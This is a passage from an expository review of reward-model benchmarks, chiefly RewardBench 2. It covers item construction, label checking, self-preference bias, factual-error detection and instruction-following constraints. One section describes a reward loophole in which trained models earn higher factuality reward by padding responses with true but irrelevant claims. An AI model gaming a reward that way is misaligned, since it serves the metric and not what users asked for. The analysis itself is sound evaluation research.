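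*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that 68% was not a hard limit. It tested two reward models on held-out Arena votes, again without ties.

| Type of prompt | Reward model trained on Arena's data | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 74.2% | 59.6% |

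The company that runs the voting site owns the first model and trained it on more than five million human preference pairs. The samples are small, from 120 to 376 pairs, and both the chatbots and the prompts differ from those in PPE, so the percentages are not directly comparable with PPE's. Still, a model that agrees with 74% of votes on everyday questions shows that those votes are more predictable than the PPE results suggest. Disagreement between people probably explains much of the gap between 68% and 100%, and the limitations of the 2024 judges explain some of the rest.

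### Votes or correctness labels

Frick and colleagues prefer human votes to labels from LLM judges or expert annotators because they want to keep either group's biases out of the test. The votes come from thousands of people using chatbots in the ordinary way. Frick and colleagues call the result "an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference", but that claim is too strong because the voters are all people who visit a website to compare chatbots, and more than half of what they wrote was in English.

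Malik and colleagues object to preference benchmarks because of the "subjectivity in the preferences they prescribe as optimization targets". A benchmark that rewards agreement with one group's taste encourages developers to train language models towards that taste. Malik and colleagues chose correctness labels because they wanted to measure skills such as factual accuracy and mathematics. People did much of the checking for RewardBench 2, but in most categories their task was to confirm that the label was right, not to say which response they preferred.

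A voter may favour a long, well-formatted response without noticing an error in it. Chatbot Arena publishes a version of its ratings adjusted for response style. When Frick and colleagues used the adjusted ratings to judge the language models they had trained with DPO, accuracy on human votes predicted success slightly less well, while the correctness results predicted it as well as before. The small drop suggests that style accounts for only part of what the votes contribute.

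One argument for using human judgements is that many requests have no checkable answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, which needs creativity and pace that no program can verify. A benchmark that uses only correctness labels leaves such requests out, or includes only pairs in which one response has an obvious defect. Correctness labels also still involve some human opinion. For the safety items in RewardBench 2, somebody had to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse. Malik and colleagues say they tried to be conservative where users might disagree about this, which reduces the problem by avoiding the contested cases.

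Individual reward models' scores suggest that the two kinds of label measure substantially different things. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is among the six best models that Malik and colleagues list, scoring 78.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give about 25% on most categories. On the Arena votes about coding it scored 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Noise in the votes cannot fully explain the low score, because the model trained on Arena's data agreed with 73.9% of the same votes. That model's lead shows that the votes contain a consistent pattern that a high score on RewardBench 2 does not capture. The model may still not be the better judge of code, because it may have learned what Arena users like about layout and length as well as what makes code good.

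In *EnGRICH*, a paper on training generative reward models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six public reward models on both HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. Their comparison supports the same conclusion.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UniRRM-14B | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| RM-R1-14B | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| GRAM-R²-3B | 76.4% | 50.9% |
| UltraRM-13B | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| GRAM-Qwen3-4B | 74.2% | 66.0% |
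| CE-RM-4B | 73.4% | 70.8% |

UniRRM-14B leads on both, but the model in last place on HelpSteer3 comes second on RewardBench 2. Across all six models, the rank correlation is 0.03, so the two orders are practically unrelated. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and differences of a point or two on HelpSteer3 may be chance. The models' training data also differs, and some of it may resemble one test more than the other. Still, a developer choosing between UltraRM-13B and CE-RM-4B would find that each scores higher on one of the benchmarks, by a wide margin in one case.

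Tests based on human votes and tests based on correctness labels cannot replace each other. Votes can reflect a liking for headings, which is noise if the reward model will train a mathematics tutor. But correctness labels cover little of what the user cares about if the model will choose between drafts of a wedding speech.

### One label for people who want different things

Votes and correctness labels are both limited because each item marks one response as better for everyone. Two people can send the same question and reasonably want different responses, perhaps because one is a lawyer and the other is a teenager. The usual ways of cleaning human labels make this limitation harder to see. Frick and colleagues drop ties, and Wang and colleagues discard the annotations and items with the most disagreement, so accuracy on the remaining items is weak evidence of how a reward model handles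 cases where people differ.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, make this objection to RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, even though RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios. They built a benchmark in which the best response changes with the user's stated needs. Starting from existing prompts, they had seven language models write four responses to each prompt, each in a different style. A style is defined by its level, out of five, on each of five features (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure). Any two of the four styles must differ by at least eight levels in total, for example by two levels on four features.

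A language model then wrote a new prompt for each of the four responses, meant to fit only that response. One item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". Its terse, highly formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and its long, chatty response with a request for an explanation at a community safety workshop for teenagers. The formal response is chosen for the first prompt and the chatty one for the second, with the other three responses rejected each time. Zhou and Li also added two paraphrases of every prompt, giving 1,097 items with four responses and twelve prompts each.

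The best of 24 model configurations, the language model Qwen3-235B prompted to rank the four responses, picked the right one 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an ordinary reward model with a small fraction of the parameters, reached 49.16%. The Skywork model was also much more consistent. It ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

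These scores show that reward models often fail to adjust to a preference even when the prompt describes it. They are weaker evidence about human disagreement. Language models wrote both the responses and the final prompts, two other language models reviewed them, and GPT-5.1 settled disputes. People inspected a random 20% of the data, but nobody voted on which response they preferred. A prompt can fit more than one of the four responses, so some apparent errors may be defensible.

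RMGAP also handles differing preferences by writing each one into the prompt, so that every prompt again has a single right answer. This fairly tests whether a reward model accounts for what the user asked for. But most people don't say how formal they want an answer to be, and a reward model that sees only the question can't distinguish the lawyer from the teenager. Testing that case requires information about the person, as in Personalized RewardBench, a benchmark covered in a later section.

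### Newer votes and expert checks

The operators of Chatbot Arena have continued to publish votes and prompts since PPE. *DualEval* uses two of these releases, one with about 140,000 human preferences and one with about 5,000 expert prompts. The newer data involve newer chatbots, as Frick and colleagues intended when they argued for repeating the collection.

Specialist fields need judges who know the subject, and LegalRewardBench shows one way to limit the time they spend. Huang and colleagues collected Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments, and had about 30 language models respond. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task, listing what a sound response must contain. A program or a language model scored the responses against the rubric, and the researchers formed pairs with a clear gap in score. A person then read each pair, and the benchmark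 kept only those where that person confirmed the automatic choice.

Annotators could reject the automatic label but did not label the pairs independently, and someone who has seen a plausible verdict may be inclined to accept it. The final set also excludes pairs on which an annotator disagreed with the automatic score, which could have revealed where the rubric was wrong.

On the 1,331 remaining pairs, language models prompted as judges did best, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 86.9%. The best ordinary reward model was again Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, at 78.1%. A sister model built on Llama 3.1 scored 70.9%, although it leads the RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues with 84.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results of many reward models to a lack of good legal preference data. Language may also matter, since a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese company's language model, could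 have an advantage on Chinese text that has nothing to do with law.

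## How RewardBench 2 chooses prompts and responses and computes a score

RewardBench 2 combines prompts from real users with correctness labels. Malik and colleagues, nearly all of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released it in June 2025. The paper was published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, whose website lists it as *RewardEval*. The benchmark has 1,865 items. Each prompt is a single message, so the benchmark does not test how a reward model handles later turns of a conversation.

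### From a chat log to a test item

The triangle question from the earlier example is a message a person sent to a chatbot, and it comes from WildChat, whose users agree to share their conversations. The public WildChat corpus contains 1 million conversations with ChatGPT and more than 2.5 million turns, according to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean.

Malik and colleagues sorted WildChat's unreleased messages with QuRater, a model that rates text quality, and a topic classifier. They also inspected the results by hand. They used a program from Tulu 3, Ai2's family of open language models, to look for overlap with the twenty evaluations mentioned earlier. Their first selection had about 3,000 prompts, and further checking and filtering removed more than a third of them.

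Malik and colleagues used eight language models, some of them specialised in mathematics, to generate responses for the mathematics category. They took the answer that most responses gave as the reference. Each item combines one response that matched the reference with three that did not. They also built the other categories by collecting prompts, then generating responses, then checking them, but the checks differ a lot.

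| Category | Items | Source of the prompts | How the builders checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Users | Two LLM judges had to agree; people spot-checked |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Users, with an added constraint | Programs tested the constraint; people read every item |
| Mathematics | 183 | Users | Majority vote; people read every item |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, a dataset from 2024 | GPT-4o applied rubrics; people read every item |
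| Focus (relevance) | 495 | Users | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties (many right answers) | 102 | The builders, with help from AI models | People checked by hand |

The four categories with users' prompts have 1,313 items in total, roughly 70% of the benchmark, and these are the prompts Malik and colleagues call unseen. The Safety prompts are not unseen in the same sense, because they are adapted from a dataset that was about a year old when the benchmark appeared.

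The table also shows how much the labels depend on automatic methods. People confirmed every label in four categories, which hold 895 items. The other 970 items, just over half the benchmark, are in Factuality and Focus, where people looked only at samples or at the method.

The builders looked for good prompts that suited their categories, so the prompts are not a random sample of what people ask chatbots. Code supplied 984 of the 2,985 pairs in the original RewardBench but has no category in RewardBench 2, so a developer who wants a reward model for programming needs another benchmark.

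### Why so many models wrote the responses

People wrote some of the responses, and twenty language models wrote the rest. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct contributed to every category except Ties, which was built separately. Precise instruction following uses only five models, all strong, because the task is difficult. Safety has the most varied pool, with twelve models, eight of which appear in no other category. Most newer models correctly decline harmful requests, so the bad responses had to come from small, old or deliberately permissive models.

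One reason for the variety is that reward models favour text from the language model they were built on. Other researchers had already found that LLM judges tend to prefer their own writing, and Malik and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models show a similar preference. They collected responses from eight language models to each of 977 chat prompts and scored all the responses with many reward models. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers used each one's scores to rank the eight responses to each prompt, then averaged the ranks over all prompts.

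The experiment compares how different reward models rank the same responses, so it does not matter that the eight models differ in quality. If Tulu's responses were poor, every reward model would tend to rank them low. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models likewise favoured responses from related models. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight but statistically significant.

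Training data had a similar effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses that a Tulu model wrote, favored Tulu's text more than those trained on Skywork's data. But the preference for the base model remained among reward models trained on the same data, so greater exposure to Tulu data among Tulu-based reward models doesn't fully explain it.

If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and a Qwen model wrote every rejected one, a reward model built on Qwen would lean towards the wrong response on every item, which could distort the benchmark's results. When many models write both good and bad responses, the same bias helps on some items and hurts on others. It has no effect in precise instruction following, because one model writes all four responses to a prompt.

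The effects may not cancel out in the other categories, because stronger models probably supply more of the chosen responses. Thirteen of the twenty models in the pool are Llama or Qwen models or descend from them, and none is from Google, although several high-scoring reward models are built on Google's Gemma. Malik and colleagues did not measure how much the preference raises or lowers RewardBench 2 scores. The preference is slight, so it is more likely to matter when comparing two reward models with nearly equal scores than when comparing a good one with a bad one.

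### Six category scores and one average

Every category except Ties uses the accuracy rule from the triangle example. Ties items have several right answers, so they need a different rule, which a later section explains. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores. The whole test takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion.

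The table gives the published results for 8 of the 21 models that Malik and colleagues list. An asterisk marks the ones they class as LLM judges.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b* | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
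| PGRM | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash* | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4* | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

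According to the paper's introduction, the leading models score below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% on mathematics, but its results table includes scores well above both figures. Focus is already close to saturation, with 10 of the 21 listed models above 95%.

Because the average gives every category equal weight, the 102 items in Ties count for as much as the 495 in Focus. One more correct item in precise instruction following adds 0.10 points to the overall score, while one more in Focus adds 0.03. This weighting can change which model ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 79.5 to 78.4 because it is much better at precise instruction following and mathematics, which have few items. If every item counted equally, the Skywork model would lead by 84.4 to 80.4.

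Equal weighting is still reasonable, because the size of a category probably depends more on how many usable items the builders could make than on how much the skill matters. But a few items in a small category can decide a ranking. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats the runner-up, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, by two points. It got 19 more items right in precise instruction following, which is worth two points by itself, and the differences in the other five categories almost exactly cancel. A later section covers how much of a margin like this could be due to chance.

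An average can also hide large differences between reward models. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different data. The best one trained on Tulu's preference data averaged 69.4, and the best one trained on Skywork's averaged 70.5. But the Tulu model scored 75.4 on Factuality and 76.2 on Focus, while the Skywork model scored 62.5 and 92.3. Training on both datasets together gave an average of 72.8.

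*VERA* (2026), a paper on adapting LLM judges, contains a more worrying case. The researchers trained two judges further on other judges' verdicts and on Arena votes, with no training aimed at safety. The Safety score of the smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 81.4 to 50.4, yet its average fell by less than two points, from 66.9 to 65.2. The larger judge, with 14 billion parameters, lost 24 points on Safety while its average rose slightly, from 67.1 to 67.4. A developer who chose between versions by the average alone would have preferred the adapted version of the larger judge. (These averages are not comparable with the published ones because the paper scores Ties differently, but they are comparable with each other.)

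### Partial credit for judges that give equal ratings

Malik and colleagues tested LLM judges both by ranking and by rating, as described earlier. In the rating version, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and they treat these ratings like a reward model's scores.

Ties are a problem in the rating version because a judge with ten marks to choose from often gives several responses the same one. Ordinary reward models rarely have this problem. If the chosen response shares the highest mark with one other response, the judge scores 0.5 for the item. The score is 0.33 if it shares the mark with two others and 0.25 if all four marks are equal. For example, if the marks are 9, 9, 6 and 4, the judge scores 0.5 when the chosen response has a 9 and 0 when it has the 6.

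The fractions are the scores the judge would get on average if ties were broken at random. A judge that gave every response an 8 would score 25%, the same as guessing, so it gains nothing from ties. Ties are rare overall, with fractions appearing in about 2% of the item-by-item records that Stanford's AIMS Lab stores for 188 systems.

Judges accessed through a company's API may also be at a disadvantage in the Safety category. Malik and colleagues note that the company's content filters may have blocked some requests. If so, a low Safety score would partly reflect the filter rather than the judge's ratings of the responses.

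### Scores since publication

The best scores rose quickly at first. Gemini 2.5 Flash topped the leaderboard when the benchmark came out, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025), but it is seventh in the conference version of the paper, more than six points behind the leader.

Progress in 2026 has been slower, at least in published papers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, report 85.0, less than a point above the Skywork model. Their system gives a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, a folder of evaluation materials such as rubrics, checklists and a tool for running Python code. The model follows an instruction file to pick the materials that suit the prompt, records what it finds for each criterion, and only then chooses a response. The same model scored 81.1 as a plain judge. When Chen and colleagues pasted the materials directly into its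 prompt, the score fell to 77.7, so the improvement came from using them selectively.

Chen and colleagues also report 86.0 for a version that received extra evidence about individual items, such as constraints specific to a prompt. Other models did not have this evidence, so 85.0 is the fairer figure to compare with their scores. That comparison still needs some caution because Chen and colleagues ran the tests themselves. They also assembled the materials partly from benchmark documentation, which may have given the judge information about what benchmark builders count as a good response. Other developers may also have reached higher scores without publishing a paper.

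RewardBench 2 still separates reward models that score well below these scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 existing reward models and judges, which score from 45.5 to 78.2, with two new models that score 65.6 and 65.7. The new models draw several rewards at random from a learned distribution and average them. One of them scored 56.5 with a single draw and 65.6 with 32, so its score depends heavily on how much computation the tester allows.

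Results for a fixed reward model seem easier to reproduce. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on comparing responses across prompts, reports category scores for two reward models that also appear in Malik and colleagues' table. The two sets of scores are within two points of each other in all five categories that *Poolwise* covers.

Many papers change the test, which is a bigger obstacle to comparing them. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out Ties because its judges must pick a single best response. This can change which model ranks higher. In the published table, PGRM beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 80.0 to 78.4, but without Ties it would lose by 78.2 to 79.5. *Beyond Rubrics* also takes its development items from the remaining categories, which leaves only 60 items for testing precise instruction following.

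*RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, uses only the mathematics and safety items and scores them differently. It compares the chosen response with each of the three rejected ones and counts an item as correct only if the model gets all three comparisons right. For a reward model that gives each response one fixed score, this is the same as the official rule. But a generative model can judge the three comparisons separately. If it guesses on each, it has a 12.5% chance of getting the item right, compared with 25% under the official rule.

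## Testing for factual errors

A response can answer the question and read well but still contain a false date. People need outside knowledge to spot the error, but they can judge tone and layout at a glance. A reward model trained on their comparisons can therefore learn to score confident prose highly whether or not it is true. Among the RewardBench 2 categories, Factuality scores correlated most closely with best-of-N results.

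Training that rewards correct answers can still make this problem worse. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared pairs of related language models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, where only one of the two had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. On three benchmarks, the models with that training hallucinated (stated false things as fact) much more often. So did smaller models that had merely trained on R1's written reasoning. Most of the errors the researchers examined came from wrong reasoning steps. They suspect this happens because the reward depends only on the final answer.

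### How RewardBench 2 builds an item

For each prompt, Malik and colleagues collected natural responses, in which a language model answers as usual, and induced responses, in which the model is also told to make subtle factual errors. Nine models wrote the responses, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o labeled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones to make each item. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers dropped the items where its choice didn't match GPT-4o's label, around 30% of the total.

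The label therefore depends on how the judges assessed a response, not on the instruction used to generate it, and a natural response that contains a mistake can be labeled as rejected. GPT-4o judged whether each response was accurate, while Claude only compared the responses, so Claude's agreement confirms that the chosen response is the best of the four, but not that it is free of errors.

The example prompt in the paper is a question about the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One rejected response correctly gives each Test team two innings with no limit on overs, but adds a time limit of 90 minutes per innings, which can't be right for a match that can last five days. Another gives each team at least four innings, but the two teams play at most four in total. The third describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which does not exist. All three responses address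 the question, and the 90-minute limit appears in brackets in an otherwise sound paragraph. A reward model needs some knowledge of cricket to score these responses below the chosen one for the right reason.

The size of the category is slightly unclear. Malik and colleagues list 475 items in their main table but 213 natural and 269 induced "completions" in the appendix, which makes 482, and they do not explain the difference. Since 475 items contain 1,425 rejected responses, the appendix figures probably count items by the kind of error in their rejected responses. If so, about 44% of the items test natural errors.

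### Natural and planted errors

Malik and colleagues also built trial versions of the category in which the rejected responses contained only natural errors, only induced errors, or a mixture. Reward models scored lowest on the version with only natural errors. The team concluded that reward models are good at detecting induced errors, but published no accuracy figures for the comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown. They chose the mixture because natural errors alone would have produced fewer items.

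One likely reason for the difference is that a model told to insert an error writes something it could itself recognise as false. When a model makes a natural mistake, it has given the false statement a high probability, and a reward model built on a similar language model may do the same. Labelling errors may also contribute. The label on an induced error is supported by the instruction to make a mistake as well as by the judges' verdict. Wrong labels are probably more common among the natural errors, where there is only the verdict, and they lower the scores of reward models that judged correctly.

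The ablation implies that scores on tests made entirely of planted errors overstate how well a reward model would catch the mistakes that language models make unprompted. There is less reason to distrust the rankings, because scores on the different versions correlated at above 0.85. Reward models that did well on one version generally did well on the others, though those with close scores could still rank in a different order.

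Planting an error can also fail outright. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes an RM-Bench pair about opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken dish. The planted error, calling the dish a soup instead of a curry, was minor, and the rejected recipe had the more authentic spice paste.

Planting errors lets the tester control where they appear. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, had Gemini 2.5 write responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to 100 prompts. They made two copies of each response, inserting a false statement into one and a similar true statement at the same place in the other. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, did well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally did worse on longer ones, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model was less affected by length,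 but it caught errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones. The test covered only these two models. If other reward models also catch late errors more reliably, training with them would discourage false statements near the end of a response more strongly than earlier ones.

### When both judges are wrong

Requiring two judges to agree removes most of the mistakes they make independently. Suppose GPT-4o mislabels 20 of 100 items, and Claude picks the most accurate response 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Claude then agrees with 64 of the 80 correct labels and only about one of the 20 wrong ones, so about 2% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

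If Claude shares GPT-4o's false belief on 10 of the 20 mislabeled items, it confirms all ten, and about 14% of the surviving labels are wrong. These shared errors are hard to detect from the number of dropped items, because the filter removes 35% of the items when the mistakes are independent and 25% when half of them are shared, and the actual figure is around 30%.

One Factuality item asks for a comparison of handheld organisers from 1985 and 1988. According to Land and Bikel, the chosen response invents some of the hardware details, including the processor, while a rejected response gives correct details for devices from neighbouring years. Both judges preferred the response with the invented details. Land and Bikel consider either choice defensible because neither response fully answers the question. Their audit flagged 37 of the 380 Factuality items they tested as likely mislabels. A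 later section discusses how such errors affect a ranking.

Dropping disputed items also has a drawback, because judges are likely to disagree about obscure or complicated facts. If a reward model scored 80% on the items the builders kept and 40% on the 30% they dropped, its score on the whole set would be 68%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3 on Factuality when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge, even though every item is in the category because this model once picked the chosen response. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain most of the points it lost. Random variation and tied ratings may explain some of them. Another possible cause is that the test asks for the best response rather than the most accurate one, so style and completeness could outweigh a false detail that the model is able to detect.

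Training data has a large effect on Factuality scores. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an intermediate version of Ai2's own language model. The best one trained on Tulu's preference data scored 74.3, and the best one trained on Skywork's scored 62.9. Tulu's data also produced higher scores with the four other starting models of similar size, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model to the 70-billion-parameter one added only 5.3 points when both were trained on Tulu's data.

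Some of the advantage from training on Tulu's data may come from matching GPT-4o's judgments, including its mistakes, rather than from learning more about facts. GPT-4o supplied the preferences in Tulu's 270,000 pairs and also sorted the responses for the Factuality category. Claude's check should limit this effect. Tulu's dataset is also more than three times the size of Skywork's, which may explain part of the advantage.

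Scores on the correctness half of PPE, where no LLM judge decides the labels, somewhat support this suspicion. Six reward models trained on Tulu's data from the same starting model scored between 57.5 and 61.0, and two trained on Skywork's scored 59.3 and 59.5. The comparison is rough because this half also covers mathematics, code and instruction following, but it shows no clear advantage for Tulu's data.

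### Labels from an answer key

Two of PPE's five correctness benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, test knowledge, and their labels come from an answer key. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and GPQA questions have four. The table shows some of the results Frick and colleagues published for PPE's pairs, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
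| Claude 3.5, prompted as a judge | 81% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 59% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 53% |

Athene-RM-70B was the best ordinary reward model on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but even it was not far above chance on GPQA. One reason is that the science is difficult, but lucky guesses probably contribute too, since a reward model has little basis for scoring them above wrong answers. Frick and colleagues tried to filter out lucky guesses by dropping questions with fewer than 4 correct responses in 32. But a language model that guesses on a four-option question still gets about 8 of 32 attempts right, so the question stays in. With ten options, guessing produces about 3 correct responses in 32, so the filter removes more of these questions from MMLU-Pro.

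An answer key also covers only the final choice, so a response can make several false statements and still count as correct if it ends with the right letter. The labels in the Factuality category are meant to cover everything a response says, which is closer to what a chatbot's user needs.

Answer keys can be wrong too. One MMLU-Pro question asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels along its curved path. The correct answer, 209.1 metres, is among the options, but Land and Bikel found that the key gives 198.7. JudgeBench uses the same key, so it labels a response with 198.7 as chosen and one with 202.7 as rejected, although both are wrong. Anyone who can calculate the curve's length can find this mistake, but a false belief that two judges share will go unnoticed until somebody suspects it.

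Land and Bikel also report that reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, and worse on factual multiple-choice questions. They interpret this as specialisation in style over factual knowledge. The effect was modest, and the results provide little evidence about facts in the ordinary sense, because only 165 of the roughly 6,400 multiple-choice questions came from GPQA and the rest were mathematics problems.

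### Checking claims against documents

Looking claims up makes a test depend less on what the judge already believes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) measures hallucination in long responses this way. GPT-4.1 splits a response into single claims, a search returns ten 100-word passages about the subject, and GPT-4.1 mini checks whether the passages support each claim. A popular misconception should fail unless one of the passages repeats it. However, a true claim also fails if the passages don't mention it, and the method needs a subject that people have written about.

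With labels for individual sentences, researchers can test whether a reward model has found the error itself. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), 86.86% of the answers in the dataset were correct, so a model that approved every answer would have high accuracy without detecting any errors. The researchers therefore used the F1 score for incorrect sentences, which is high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. They also measured how often a reward model picked out the worst answer to a question.

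Developers can use checks of this kind directly as a training reward, but a reward for true statements has its own loophole. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives a well-formed response the reward

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

Here T is the number of claims, F is the number of correct ones, and λ and μ are weights. W is 1 if a language model rates the response above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. If a response makes nine claims, all correct, its first term is 9/10, or 0.90. Adding ten more true claims raises the first term to 19/20, or 0.95, and also raises the second term. This happens even if the new claims have nothing to do with the question, because only the W term can penalize irrelevant claims.

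*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this happening with FactGRPO, a reward that also combines factuality and relevance. In biographies, the average reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. RewardBench 2 tests relevance separately, in its Focus category, so a high Factuality score does not show that a reward model would avoid rewarding such padding.

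## Testing for precise instruction following

People often add rules about form to a request, such as a word limit or a ban on bullet points. Anyone who reads the response carefully can see when it breaks such a rule, which is not true of a factual error. Researchers call a rule a verifiable constraint if a program can check it, and they call the skill of obeying such constraints precise instruction following.

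Malik and colleagues give the example "Answer without the letter u". A program can check this by searching the response for a "u". A reward model may well miss a violation, because most of the preferences it was trained on probably depended on how helpful, accurate or well written a response was. It also processes text as tokens, which often contain several letters. An ordinary reward model outputs its score without written reasoning, so it can't check the words one by one. A clear response with one stray "u" can therefore score higher than an awkward one that avoids the letter.

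The best-known test of this skill in language models is IFEval, which has 25 constraint templates. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, report that many leading models score above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They argue that most models have overfitted to those 25 templates. Their own benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, each with a checking program in Python. Some of the constraints came from people who use language models, and the team wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. (A different benchmark for reward models, which *VerIF* (2025) uses to compare checking methods, is also called IFBench.)

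### From a user's prompt to a test item

For its Precise IF category, RewardBench 2 appends a constraint from the IFBench taxonomy to a user's prompt. It uses a manual check to confirm that the two fit together, since a rule about variable names, for instance, makes sense only for code. The letter-u rule is not among IFBench's 58 published constraints, so RewardBench 2 may have used an earlier or wider list.

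A language model then answered the combined prompt several times, and a program called a verifier function checked whether each response followed the rule. Each item consists of one response that passed and three that failed, so the category contains only prompts on which the model sometimes followed the rule and sometimes broke it.

In the example from Malik and colleagues, a user asked for the root meaning of politics, and the builders added "Please use an emoji at the end of every sentence." A verifier for this rule can split the response into sentences and check that each one ends with an emoji. All four responses trace the word to the Greek "politikos" and translate it in the same words. The chosen response ends every sentence with an emoji, while one rejected response has three emojis after its last sentence and none before. Someone who ignored the emojis would have little reason to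 prefer any of the four, and someone who dislikes emojis might even prefer the responses with fewer.

The verifier can only pass or fail a response, so one that misses a single emoji fails just like one with no emojis. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test for LLM judges, has a third label, "partial", for such cases.

### When obeying the rule spoils the answer

In each item, a model must answer a question and obey a constraint, and Malik and colleagues say it is "not clear a priori which is more important". Suppose a strong model explains politics well but leaves out the required emojis, while a weak model includes them all in a muddled explanation. Nobody can say which response is better without knowing how much the user cares about emojis.

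Some constraints make this conflict unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary of the text would almost certainly break that rule.

RewardBench 2 addresses the problem in three ways. It takes all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, so that differences in ability between models do not affect the comparison. It excludes the strictest word-level constraints, including the alphabet rule. It also checks every item manually to confirm that obeying the constraint did not make the chosen response worse in other ways.

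Taking an item's responses from a single model does not fully equalise their quality, because a model's responses that follow the constraint can be worse than those that don't. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well four models' IFBench responses answered the prompts with the constraint removed. Following the constraint correlated most positively with the rating for Tulu 3 70B and most negatively for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Both models are among the five that wrote responses for the Precise IF category. In items with Qwen's responses, the chosen response may therefore tend to be the poorer answer, and only the manual check guards against this.

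Even with these measures, the constraints come from the researchers rather than the users. The person who asked about politics, for example, did not ask for emojis. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that constraints chosen because a program can check them may seem "unnatural or contrived". A user's own rule usually has a purpose, such as fitting a text into a form with a character limit, and that purpose helps a reader judge how serious a breach is. An arbitrary rule about emojis offers no such help, so the category tests whether a reward model enforces a rule but provides little evidence of whether it weighs the rule sensibly.

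### Low scores, even for large models

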